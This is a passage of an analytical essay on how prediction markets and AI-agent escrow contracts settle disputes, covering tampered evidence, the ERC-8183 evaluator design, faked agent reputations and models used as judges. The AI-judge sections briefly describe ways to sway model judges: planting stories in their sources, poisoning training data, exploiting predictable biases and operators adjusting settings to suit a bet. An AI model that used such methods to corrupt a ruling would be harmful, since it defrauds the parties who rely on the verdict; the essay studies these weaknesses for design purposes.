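The Institute for the Study of War confirmed part of this in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), apologising for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" made on the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time, and removed before work began the next morning. The statement doesn't mention betting or give a motive. 404 Media timed the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, many hours earlier, so at least one of the times seems to be wrong. The suspicion that someone made the edit for money rests on a coincidence in timing, which is therefore less exact than it first appears.

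The institute now puts a note on the map while staff are editing it, and another when the changes are final. Careful readers can see which version to trust, but the notes can protect traders only if the market waits for the final version. The institute also told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps to settle bets.

**The Paris thermometer.** Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The readings suddenly jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the second jump, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C, took twelve minutes, while humidity plunged. People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's total was more than twice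 the usual amount. One trader made more than $21,000 on the second day.

Météo-France, the national weather service, told DL News that it had filed a police complaint about tampering, based on "physical findings" on an instrument and an analysis of the data. This is good evidence that someone interfered with the station, but it doesn't show who did it or whether the winning traders were involved. The authorities were still investigating in late April, according to NPR (2026).

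Ruben Hallali was one of the people who reported the anomaly. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out according to the same weather readings, so he was already watching the station for those clients and noticed quickly. He also pointed out a danger to people who had never placed a bet, since pilots and air traffic controllers use the readings for take-offs and landings.

On 19 April Polymarket began using data from another airport, Le Bourget. Its markets no longer relied on the suspect station, but each still depended on a single location. Comparing several nearby stations would have been more robust, because a 5°C jump at only one of them would stand out.

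**The missile report.** On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit an area outside Jerusalem. He didn't know that a market on Polymarket depended on whether a missile had struck Israel that day without being intercepted. People had bet $14 million on it, according to CTech's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter into a target*.

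People who had bet against a strike pressed Fabian to change his story. At least one offered him a share of the profits, and others threatened his life and his family, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian said he was frightened enough to consider revising the report, but he stood by it, went to the police and published his own account. Newser's *He Reported on Iran Missile Strike. Then the Threats Came* reported that Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian had no stake in the market and was not paid for providing information to it.

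### Voters, wording or evidence

The cases compare as follows.

| Case | What people influenced or tried to influence | Did it change the result? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augur | The wording | Yes, under Augur's own rules | People could trade "invalid" as an outcome |
| Kleros | The voters, with bribes | The reported bribe failed; a cat got in unchallenged | Kleros planned to let users challenge accepted entries |
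| Beanstalk | The voters, with borrowed money | Yes | Not comparable, as no dispute was being judged |
| Five-minute bitcoin | The evidence, by trading | Very probably, in many windows | Polymarket averaged the price |
| Ukraine map | The evidence | Yes, according to 404 Media | The institute labelled unfinished maps |
| Paris temperature | The evidence | Probably; police were investigating | Polymarket changed the station |
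| Missile report | The evidence, with money and threats | No, the reporter refused | Polymarket said it banned accounts |

The problem isn't limited to UMA, and protecting the vote solves only part of it. The stake requirement that Liu and colleagues propose makes it expensive to buy a false ruling, but a trader who can alter the evidence doesn't have to buy one. If a market's rules name a particular thermometer, an honest voter has to accept its reading unless the rules make an exception for tampering. A voter who suspects tampering and votes against the reading may end up in the minority and lose stake.

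Better evidence rules wouldn't have helped Augur's traders, whose markets were flawed from the day they opened, and a larger jury wouldn't have caught the cat. Each remedy protects one stage of the process, so someone with enough money at stake can look for a stage that is still exposed.

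## Who judges the work when AI agents hire each other?

An AI agent that buys a data set from an agent it doesn't know may get poor work if it pays first. If it pays afterwards, the seller may never receive the money. The usual solution is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller has done the work. Someone still has to decide whether the work was good enough, so these contracts need an adjudicator, as prediction markets do.

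*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for such contracts on Ethereum. The Ethereum Foundation and Virtuals, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, introduced the proposal in February 2026. It was still a draft in late November.

### From an open job to a payout

Each job has a client, who pays for it, a provider, who does the work, and an evaluator, who judges it. Each party is simply an address on the blockchain, which could belong to a person, an AI agent or a smart contract. A job goes through four stages:

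- *Open*: The client creates the job, names the evaluator and sets an expiry time. Once there is a provider and a price, the client either pays the money into the contract or cancels.
- *Funded*: The contract holds the money. The provider can submit work, and the evaluator can reject the job even before seeing any. The client can no longer cancel.
- *Submitted*: The provider has handed in the work. Only the evaluator can now complete the job, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client.
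- *Terminal*: The job has ended as completed, rejected or expired, and nobody can reopen it.

After the expiry time, anyone can trigger a full refund to the client, even if the provider submitted the work on time. The refund isn't automatic, so the evaluator can still rule until somebody triggers it. If the evaluator does nothing, the client usually gets the refund. At UMA, by contrast, if nobody challenges an answer during the challenge window, the outcome favours whoever proposed it.

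### Half a data set for 100 dollars

Suppose an agent agrees to pay $100 for records of 10,000 house sales, and the provider delivers 5,000 correct ones. The provider submits a hash, a short code that identifies the file's exact contents, and sends the file outside the blockchain. The evaluator must then either complete or reject the job.

The example code published with the standard also lets the contract's operator deduct a platform fee and an evaluator fee when a job is completed. With invented fees of 2% and 3%, the payment would be divided as follows.

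| Ruling | Provider gets | Client gets back | Platform gets | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | $95 | $0 | $2 | $3 |
| Rejected | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Expired without a ruling | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

If half the records are worth half the price, every one of these results is off by about $50. Completing the job makes the client pay for 5,000 records that don't exist. Rejecting it leaves the provider with nothing, and the client may still have the 5,000 records the provider did produce, because the contract controls only the money. The all-or-nothing rule also makes influence over the evaluator more valuable, because the ruling decides who gets all $100 when only $50 is in dispute. UMA's voters, by contrast, can split a market evenly when neither answer applies.

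The two agents could have avoided this by agreeing on two jobs of 5,000 records at $50 each. The evaluator would mark one complete and reject the other, and each side would end up with about $50. That works only if the agents know beforehand how the work might fall short. Splitting the job this way wouldn't have helped if the provider had delivered all 10,000 records with half the columns missing.

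OKX's *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* proposes releasing the money in stages, with a check before each larger payment. OKX, a cryptocurrency company with its own payment system for agents, announced that it was joining as a co-author and adding this feature. In late November, the standard's text did not include the feature and still listed only the four original authors.

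### Where could someone influence the evaluator?

Most of the differences from a UMA vote come from having a single judge whom one side picks.

| Question | ERC-8183 evaluator | UMA vote |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judge? | The client, when creating the job | Nobody; anyone who stakes tokens can vote |
| Can an interested party judge? | Yes; the text expressly allows the client and doesn't exclude the provider | Yes; voters can hold shares in the market |
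| Can anyone replace the judge? | No, not once the job exists | Voters can join or leave between votes |
| Who pays the judge? | The text sets no fee; the example code can pay one out of the escrow if the job is completed | UMA, with new tokens and penalties from other voters |
| Does the judge need a record? | No | No, though anyone can look up an address's past votes |
| Can anyone overturn the ruling? | No | No |

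The most obvious way for a client to capture the evaluation is to choose an evaluator it controls. The provider can see the evaluator's address before starting and turn the job down, which protects the provider if it can find out who is behind the address. But it can learn very little from a new address with no history.

Crapis and colleagues argue that providers are safer because the client can't take the money back once the job is funded. That is true when the evaluator is independent, but a client who is also the evaluator can reject the job at any time before it is completed, even after reading the work.

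The evaluator's pay could favour the other side. In the example, the evaluator earns $3 for approving the half-finished data set and nothing for rejecting it. But an evaluator who wants more work also has a reason to please clients, who choose the evaluator. It isn't obvious which incentive would be stronger, but neither depends on the quality of the data. UMA's payments have a different flaw, since they reward voters for predicting the majority.

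Anyone who can influence the one evaluator can decide a job, whereas deciding an answer at UMA takes 65% of the staked tokens. The standard allows the evaluator to be a smart contract, which could collect votes from a panel or check a mathematical proof. A careful client and provider could agree on an evaluator that is much harder to capture, but nothing requires them to.

Besides the evaluator, another weak point is the "hook", an extra program that the client may attach to run before and after most steps. Crapis and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious hook can block a ruling until the job expires, when the client gets the money back. The example code accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved. But the administrator can also replace the contract's program, so both sides have to trust the administrator.

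In the standard, Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily" and that there is no dispute resolution. They write that high-value jobs should use reputation or staking, but leave the design of both to others.

### What did other developers say?

Early in the *ERC-8183* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for discussing Ethereum standards, a user called wjmelements objected that the proposal was ordinary escrow with nothing especially "agentic" about it. He also thought that payment should be the default, since disputes should be rare in a healthy market. That would reverse the expiry rule, so an evaluator who did nothing would favour the provider.

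Another user, clawplaza, had run a similar system outside the blockchain since December 2025, with an AI coordinator judging the work, and found that the evaluator was "where the real complexity lives". ThoughtProof, which develops evaluation software, replied that one AI coordinator was a single point of failure and proposed having several models agree. Projects such as GenLayer and Internet Court also use AI models to resolve disputes.

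In the *ERC-8183* thread, agenttech, who was working on a related insurance proposal, raised a more serious objection. The same person could control the provider and the evaluator through different addresses. The evaluator would approve the job and the provider would get the money. The client would get nothing, but the record would look like that of a successful job. Conversely, a client acting as evaluator could reject honest work. In either case, the victim could not appeal.

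agenttech didn't regard this as a flaw in the standard, because a minimal standard can leave such checks to the software built on it. But he or she wanted the text to state openly that it assumes independent roles, and suggested an arbitrator who could review the evaluator's decision.

Bakugo32, a developer from the Demsys project, offered the most detailed remedy. Demsys had built a register of evaluators who stake tokens. For each job, its program draws one evaluator at random, with the odds weighted by stake, as Kleros does. The program can take the stake of an evaluator who makes a provably wrong ruling. New evaluators must wait at least a day before judging, which makes disposable ones slower to create.

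Random selection takes the choice away from the client, which is a clear improvement. But it departs from the text of the standard, which requires a contract to refuse any job created without an evaluator. A smart contract that served as the evaluator and made the random selection itself would comply.

The protection also depends on how the stake is distributed. Someone with 32% of the stake would be the sole judge of about 32% of the jobs. The same share would control fewer outcomes on Kleros, where juries have several people.

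Taking an evaluator's stake works only if someone can show that the ruling was wrong. That is easy if the evaluator approved an empty file, but much harder if the file contained half a data set, because either ruling is unfair to someone. Demsys's tests can't show whether the threat of losing a stake deters anyone, because it ran them on a test network with free tokens. In the *ERC-8183* thread, Bakugo32 acknowledged that the register had only two evaluators, both of which Demsys controlled. Outside evaluators joined later.

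Demsys then added a check that the evaluator's address differs from the client's and the provider's. Bakugo32 pointed out that a contract can compare addresses but can't determine whether two of them belong to the same person. Developers discussed a separate service that would estimate this from the addresses' histories, but its operator would be another party to trust.

### Mistakes in the test rulings

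The tests are more useful for showing how a ruling can go wrong when nobody is cheating. In one job, described in the *ERC-8183* thread, a provider reported processing 4,200 records. The evaluator, a program called Agent Health Monitor, never assessed the work. It rejected the job because the provider's wallet scored only 58 out of 100. The score was low because the wallet had no history, since Demsys had created it at random for the test.

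Bakugo32 observed that an evaluator who checked the output would have reached the opposite verdict, and that neither side could know in advance which kind of evaluator they would get. Demsys responded by letting evaluators publish their methods. That seems useful because a client who wants house-sale records needs to know whether the evaluator will count them. Another participant in the *ERC-8183* thread noted that evaluators have no standard format for recording what they checked, so their records are hard to compare.

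In another test, according to the *ERC-8183* thread, the monitoring program failed to read the provider's address, got an error when it looked up the wallet and rejected the job as a precaution. Its operator fixed the fault and asked to reset the job, but a rejection is final. The repaired program would also have rejected the job, again because of the wallet's score, but it couldn't have reversed the first rejection even if the score had been good.

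In a third case, ThoughtProof's software approved the work but could not record the approval, because its developers had not connected the wallet assigned to the job. If the job had used real money, the client would have received a refund at expiry for work the evaluator had approved.

Some developers didn't want rejection to be final, so that a provider could fix a small fault or the client could try someone else. The standard's proponents replied in the *ERC-8183* thread that providers should revise before they submit, since submitting means committing to their best work. Making rejection final keeps the contract simple and prevents endless resubmission, but it assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are rare enough to be tolerable.

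The proposals stood as follows in late November 2026.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Client as evaluator | In the standard |
| Smart contract as evaluator, possibly for a panel | In the standard, as an option |
| Sharing job results through ERC-8004 | In the standard, as a recommended extension |
| Stake that an evaluator can lose | The standard advises "staking" but contains no mechanism; Demsys tested one |
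| Random assignment and a waiting period | Suggestion; Demsys tested both |
| Check that the evaluator's address differs from the other two | Suggestion; Demsys tested it |
| Service that judges whether two addresses are independent | Suggestion |
| Arbitrator above the evaluator | Suggestion |
| Bond posted by the provider | Suggestion; a project called AgentBond built a test version |
| Payment in stages | OKX announced it, but it is not in the text |

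### Does ERC-8004 solve the problem of trust?

The standard recommends a companion, ERC-8004, for judging whether an agent is trustworthy. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a lasting identifier that points to a description of its services. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients. The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the job.

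An evaluator could have an identity and a reputation too, which would help a provider decide whether to accept that evaluator. But creating an identity takes almost no effort, so one owner can set up many and have them praise one another. This is known as a Sybil attack, and it can make good ratings much weaker evidence of an evaluator's quality.

The reputation registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but only from addresses it has on record as theirs. It also doesn't require feedback to come from a real customer. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 98% of feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

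*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers showing signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
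| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The method flags reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. Unrelated people can share a source, such as an exchange, so some flagged reviewers may be honest. But the estimates would have to be very far off for the ratings to be reliable, particularly on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where most rated agents have feedback only from flagged reviewers.

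Removing suspicious ratings is better than punishing the agents that received them. A developer at RNWY, a company that sells trust scores, explained in the *ERC-8183* thread that penalties would let someone hurt a rival by posting obviously fake praise for it.

Tying ratings to completed jobs would make them harder to fake, but one person could still control the client, provider and evaluator. Each completed job would then add to the agents' records while most of the money returned to their owner. The scoring rule can also encourage evaluators to approve work. In Demsys's version, completing a job improves the reputation of both the provider and the evaluator, while rejecting a job hurts the provider and does nothing for the evaluator. An evaluator who often rejects bad work would therefore build a good record more slowly than one who approves everything.

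Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage from fake ratings instead of working out which ratings are real. In their system, agents state how much money they are willing to trust to particular other agents, and a payment must follow a chain of such statements. If honest agents have extended only $20 of trust to a group of fake agents, the group can put at most $20 of the honest agents' payments at risk, however many identities it adds. The limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. But the system doesn't decide whether the work was good. The paying agent's feedback determines whether the trust becomes available again or is used up.

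The third registry, validation, comes closest to judging the work itself. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the three main networks by mid-May. A month earlier, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) had left the registry out because it held too little data.

### Proof that the agent did something

The parties to a contract can still have a dispute when there is good evidence of delivery. In the house-sales example, the hash proves which file the provider submitted and lets anyone check that it hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show whether 5,000 records were enough.

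Stone (2026) bases the draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*) on this distinction. Ben Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, which would publish the first list of arbitrators. He posted the draft through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft there, and the organisation has not endorsed this one.

Stone starts from signed logs that record each action an agent took. Software can settle disputes about the log itself, such as whether a signature is broken or an agent acted after its authority expired. Disputes over quality or unclear instructions go to arbitrators. Only the people or companies behind the agents can file a dispute, although an agent can alert its owner to a problem.

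His example is a $250 hotel booking. A business tells its agent to book a room in Portland, meaning Oregon, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine. The log proves that the agent made the booking, but the business never named the state in its instructions. The arbitrators return $175 to the buyer and give $75 to the seller. The buyer also loses half of a $25 filing fee, which brings its total loss to $87.50.

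The example leaves out the arbitrators' fee. Elsewhere, the draft sets this fee at 2% of the transaction, paid from the losing party's money. That would be $5 here, but the two payments already add up to the full $250. It also isn't clear which party has lost when both get some of the money.

For the house-sales contract, an arbitrator could award each side $50, which looks fairer than anything the ERC-8183 evaluator can do. Whether that split is right depends on how the buyer will use the records. Half of them might be worth $50 to someone estimating an average price, but almost nothing to someone who needs every sale in a city. The agents can reduce the need for judgement by listing checks in advance, such as a minimum number of records. Stone considers this essential and warns that the system will struggle if people don't do it.

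The draft would use AI panels for disputes of up to $1,000 and human arbitrators above that. It would select them at random and allow one appeal to a larger panel. Neither party could choose its judge, but one company controls the list from which judges are drawn. Stone names "arbitrator pool capture" as a remaining risk and hopes to decentralise the list later. UMA's experience suggests that opening the role to anyone with tokens wouldn't by itself spread the power widely.

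### How much real commerce uses these systems?

Promoters' figures can make this market look much larger than the part that uses escrow and evaluators. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. But Xiong and colleagues' percentages imply that only about 12,000 (7%) of the 173,000 agents registered by May had a live service, and a live service may still have no customers.

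Zhang and colleagues also report more than 160 million payments through x402, a system for paying as part of a web request, in the year before June 2026. Those payments are evidence that software is buying things, but they provide little information about evaluators. One seller in the *ERC-8183* thread used x402 to charge less than 10 cents for an instant lookup and saw no need for escrow. A buyer who gets a useless answer loses a few cents and can go elsewhere.

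There is much less evidence of ERC-8183 in use. In about May 2026, Bakugo32 welcomed another developer's system in the *ERC-8183* thread as the "first production ERC-8183 deployment we're aware of". Such remarks are only a rough guide, because another participant in the thread called his own system the only production deployment of ERC-8004 he knew of when people had already registered more than 170,000 agents. Still, Bakugo32 was following the standard closely and would probably have noticed a busy marketplace.

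Demsys was still testing with imitation dollars in May. It had planned to settle the scope of an outside security audit by mid-July, but by August it no longer gave a date, according to the *ERC-8183* thread. Stone's protocol is at an earlier stage, since his draft calls for a 90-day trial before general release to test, among other things, whether people will write usable checks.

Agents do trade on Virtuals' own marketplace. A reputation service that had scored agents there since February 2026 reported in the forum that Virtuals accepted the jobs, checked the deliveries and released the payments. The platform therefore judged the agents' work, much as Kalshi decides the outcomes its traders bet on.

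## Are AI judges harder to capture?

A language model owns no UMA tokens or Polymarket shares. It can read a market's rules and many news reports in a few minutes, for much less than a person would charge. Several companies have concluded that models should decide disputed markets and contracts, or at least give the first answer.

### A judge named in advance

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes the simplest arrangement. Its author, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, proposes that whoever creates a market should name the exact version of the model that will judge it, the prompt (the instructions the model receives) and the sources it may consult. The blockchain would record these choices before trading opens. When the market ends, the named model follows the named prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

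Traders could inspect all of this beforehand and stay away if they disliked it. Hall argues that the platform could no longer change the rules halfway through and that nobody could bribe the judge. He accepts that someone could plant stories in the sources or, with long preparation, corrupt the model's training data.

He also accepts that models make mistakes, but thinks traders can learn a model's tendencies and allow for them in the price. In his words, "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." This is in tension with his complaint that prices in badly resolved markets mix the chance of the event with guesses about the ruling, because traders who allow for a model's tendencies produce the same mixture.

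Reading a market's rules in advance also gives little indication of whether people will dispute it. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which people had later disputed. The best model told disputed markets from undisputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Traders may not be much better at predicting which markets will need a difficult ruling.

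Hall has some stake in the idea. He works with the research lab of a16z crypto, which belongs to a venture-capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, and he advises startups and blockchain protocols.

### How easily should a vote overrule the model?

Gensyn, a company developing its own oracle, would keep a token vote but make it harder for voters to overturn the first answer. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* calls an answer credibly neutral if it depends only on the facts and not on who has bet what. The company points out that a judge could meet this condition without being accurate, so it requires accuracy as well.

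Let *ε* be the chance that the model is wrong, and *α* the share of votes needed to overturn it. Suppose that someone wants a false ruling and that all the other voters are honest. If the model is right, the attacker needs *α* of the vote to overturn it. If the model is wrong, the honest voters need *α* to correct it, so the attacker can stop them with a little more than 1 − *α*. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of

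(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*.

Raising *α* lowers the first quantity and raises the second. At *α* = 1 − *ε*, both equal *ε*(1 − *ε*). For a model that errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is therefore 95%, with a vulnerability of 4.75%. If interested parties can shape the first answer, as proposers can at UMA, no threshold brings the worst case below 50%.

The 4.75% combines how often each situation arises with how small a share of the vote an attacker would need, so it isn't the chance of a false ruling. With a 95% threshold, the model's mistakes would be close to final, because anyone with slightly more than 5% of the vote could keep a wrong answer in place. A single UMA voter had about 10% in the dispute over Trump and Xi. The threshold may still be worthwhile if the model errs less often than large holders cheat, but the formula doesn't show whether it does.

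The comparison with UMA is also rough. Gensyn treats UMA as a simple majority vote and ignores its 65% threshold.

Gensyn is more worried than Hall about predictable mistakes. If a model's errors follow a pattern, someone can work out in advance which false answer it is likely to give. Gensyn suggests auditing each model on old markets and paying people to find its biases. I expect such audits to help, but dishonest traders can also see the biases that honest traders can allow for.

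### How often do models agree with the official answer?

Wen and colleagues gave five models web access and asked them to decide 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved. They told each model to use only information from before UMA's decision, ran it three times on every market and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official result in 232 markets, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well, while two versions of GPT-4o matched it 78% and 71% of the time. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

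The models were also fairly consistent. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the markets, although GPT-4o did so for only 64%.

These results are weaker evidence about contested rulings than they appear. Wen and colleagues included any resolved market with at least one dispute, and give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history. In such a market, nobody challenged the second proposal, so UMA's voters didn't decide the outcome. Nechepurenko's counts suggest that most disputed markets end this way. So in many of the 259 markets, the dispute was probably about an answer proposed too early, which is easier to judge than the meaning of "permanent".

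A larger problem is that the study treats the official result as the truth. Suppose voters decide 100 disputes, and holders with a stake in the outcome push through false answers in ten of them. A model that got every case right would score 90%, while one that matched every ruling, including the ten captured ones, would score 100%.

This could happen without intent. A model searching the web may find the arguments on each side, the market price or a report that most voters favor No, all of which help it predict the vote. The 27 markets in which DeepSeek disagreed with the official result would be the most informative to examine, preferably by people who don't know which answer came from UMA.

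### Three models on 1,189 questions

Kalshi's staff decide its markets, so a test based on those markets doesn't use the decisions of UMA's token holders as its answers, though it would still count any mistakes by the staff as correct. Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* used 1,189 Kalshi questions and gave three models the same search results for each. The best single model matched Kalshi's decision 82.42% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched it 83.43% of the time, so adding two more judges improved accuracy by about one percentage point.

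Accuracy varied widely by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of company questions. Kota also summarises a Chainlink Labs test on 1,660 large Polymarket markets, in which one model scored 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics.

Some of the mistakes resemble the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The models found sources that implied a cut of about $825 billion, but all three answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The bill had become law, and the correct answer was Yes. Adding more models that were just as cautious wouldn't have helped.

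Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider, and accuracy in that version was only 76%. He blames confident but mistaken models for talking others out of correct answers, but his counts don't support this as the main cause. The models changed their answers just 88 times, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't account for a fall of almost seven points. Most of the difference must have existed before the models saw each other's reasoning, which may be partly because Kota used separate prompts for the debate.

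When all three models on the panel agreed and their average confidence was high, as happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time, and the models' confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Kota therefore suggests sending every case without confident, unanimous agreement to people. That would save a lot of work, but the human judges whom the models were supposed to replace would still have to decide the difficult disputes.

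### The same 99 complaints, judged three times

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros's jurors. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written by Kleros's founder and two colleagues, describes a test in which they gave AI models 99 of these cases and the jurors' instructions.

| Model | Rulings for the customer | Rulings for Lemon |
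|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 came closer to the human jurors than ChatGPT did. The next version of Claude changed 11 of the 99 rulings, ten of them in Lemon's favor. If each change were equally likely to favor either side, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the new version seems to have judged differently. In one case, a customer disputed a $60 charge on a card that had been dormant for years. The older version judged that this looked like fraud. The newer one also found Lemon's defense weak, but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

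The experiment shows that the choice of model matters, even though nobody knows which rulings were correct and Kleros has a commercial reason to show that models are unreliable substitutes for its jurors. A company could run its old complaints through several models and write the most favorable one into its terms. The customer would see the model's name but might not know why the company chose it.

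Naming a version doesn't fully solve this, because the developer may withdraw it before a long-running contract ends. The parties then need a replacement, and Lemon's cases suggest that even the next version from the same developer could rule differently.

### Up to 1,500 validators

GenLayer is a blockchain system designed not to depend on any single AI model. Many computers, called validators, use AI models to judge disputes. According to GenLayer, one validator acts as leader and proposes a result. The others evaluate the case and submit encrypted votes, and the result stands if a majority agrees. GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* gives the example of a randomly chosen panel of five, of whom three must agree.

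Anyone can appeal a GenLayer verdict by posting a bond. New validators then join the original ones, and the number of validators doubles with each further appeal until there is a majority or every validator has taken part, according to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*. Unchained, which interviewed GenLayer Labs' chief executive, Albert Castellana, reports that a dispute can reach up to 1,500 validators and still get a verdict within minutes.

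GenLayer also leads Internet Court, a proposed standard for disputes between AI agents. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that 27 companies launched it on 10 July. Internet Court connects existing systems for identity, contracts and payment, including ERC-8183, and allows disputes to go to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. A token vote could therefore still decide a dispute over an agent's contract. The article discloses a business link to one of the companies it covers and doesn't describe any disputes that Internet Court has decided.

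GenLayer bases its case for large panels on Condorcet's jury theorem. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time, and larger panels do better. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, however large the panel is. GenLayer acknowledges that the theorem requires independence.

### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

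Researchers estimate this from how often judges are wrong on the same cases. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their combined error rate is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With no correlation this equals *n*, and with perfect correlation it equals 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were related, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy should have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were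 independent.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found more overlap within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so using judges from different developers may help in some tasks.

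| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt on product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kota's three models on Kalshi questions | 0.60 | 1.4 |

The last row applies the same formula to Kota's three correlations. His models all read the same search results, which probably made their errors more alike. But judges in a real dispute would often read the same reports too.

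By this formula, five judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and 1,500 are equivalent to 2.56. An appeal to a large panel can correct one validator's odd answer, but it does little about a mistake that most models share. Someone who loses because of such a mistake could pay for several appeals and get the same result each time.

Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models made a panel more independent but not always more accurate. On one test, the three frontier models alone were right 93.3% of the time, and the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time. On a harder safety test, the mixed panel did better.

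### Who chooses the validators' models?

GenLayer lets each validator's operator choose a model and keep the choice secret. GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration* calls this "greyboxing" and argues that an attacker can't prepare for a model without knowing which one will judge the case. Hall instead wants everyone to be able to see the judge in advance. That openness helps traders understand the rules, but it also makes an attack easier to rehearse.

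Operators may choose similar models and settings even if they keep them secret. GenLayer recommends a short list of models to all operators and supplies two ready-made programs for selecting among them. Its partners offer free credits for particular models. Operators also save money by using cheaper models, but they can lose rewards or stake if their answers differ from the consensus, so, like UMA's voters, each has a reason to do what the others are likely to do. GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation* warns operators to set up their own defences because attackers can target the standard settings.

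An AI judge may hold no bets itself, but its operator might. GenLayer's operators control the model, filters and prompts that their validators use, and secrecy about these settings makes it harder for anyone else to check whether an operator has adjusted them to suit a bet. Random selection of validators and majority voting limit what one operator can do, but they offer less protection if one person runs many validators.

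### Wording, favoritism and planted text

Models can also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the case. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. It also repeated each instruction unchanged, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, and on two of them the effect was large enough to matter in practice. The effect was about three times as large for ratings on a five-point scale as for the next most affected task, which is a reason to ask a judge to choose between fixed answers rather than give a rating.

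The effect can be much larger when people disagree about the right answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked models who was to blame in personal conflicts and found that 35.2% of verdicts changed across three ways of structuring the request. The dispute over Zelensky's suit is closer to a question about blame than to a football score. Fixing the prompt in advance makes the judge more consistent, but gives whoever writes it some influence over the result.

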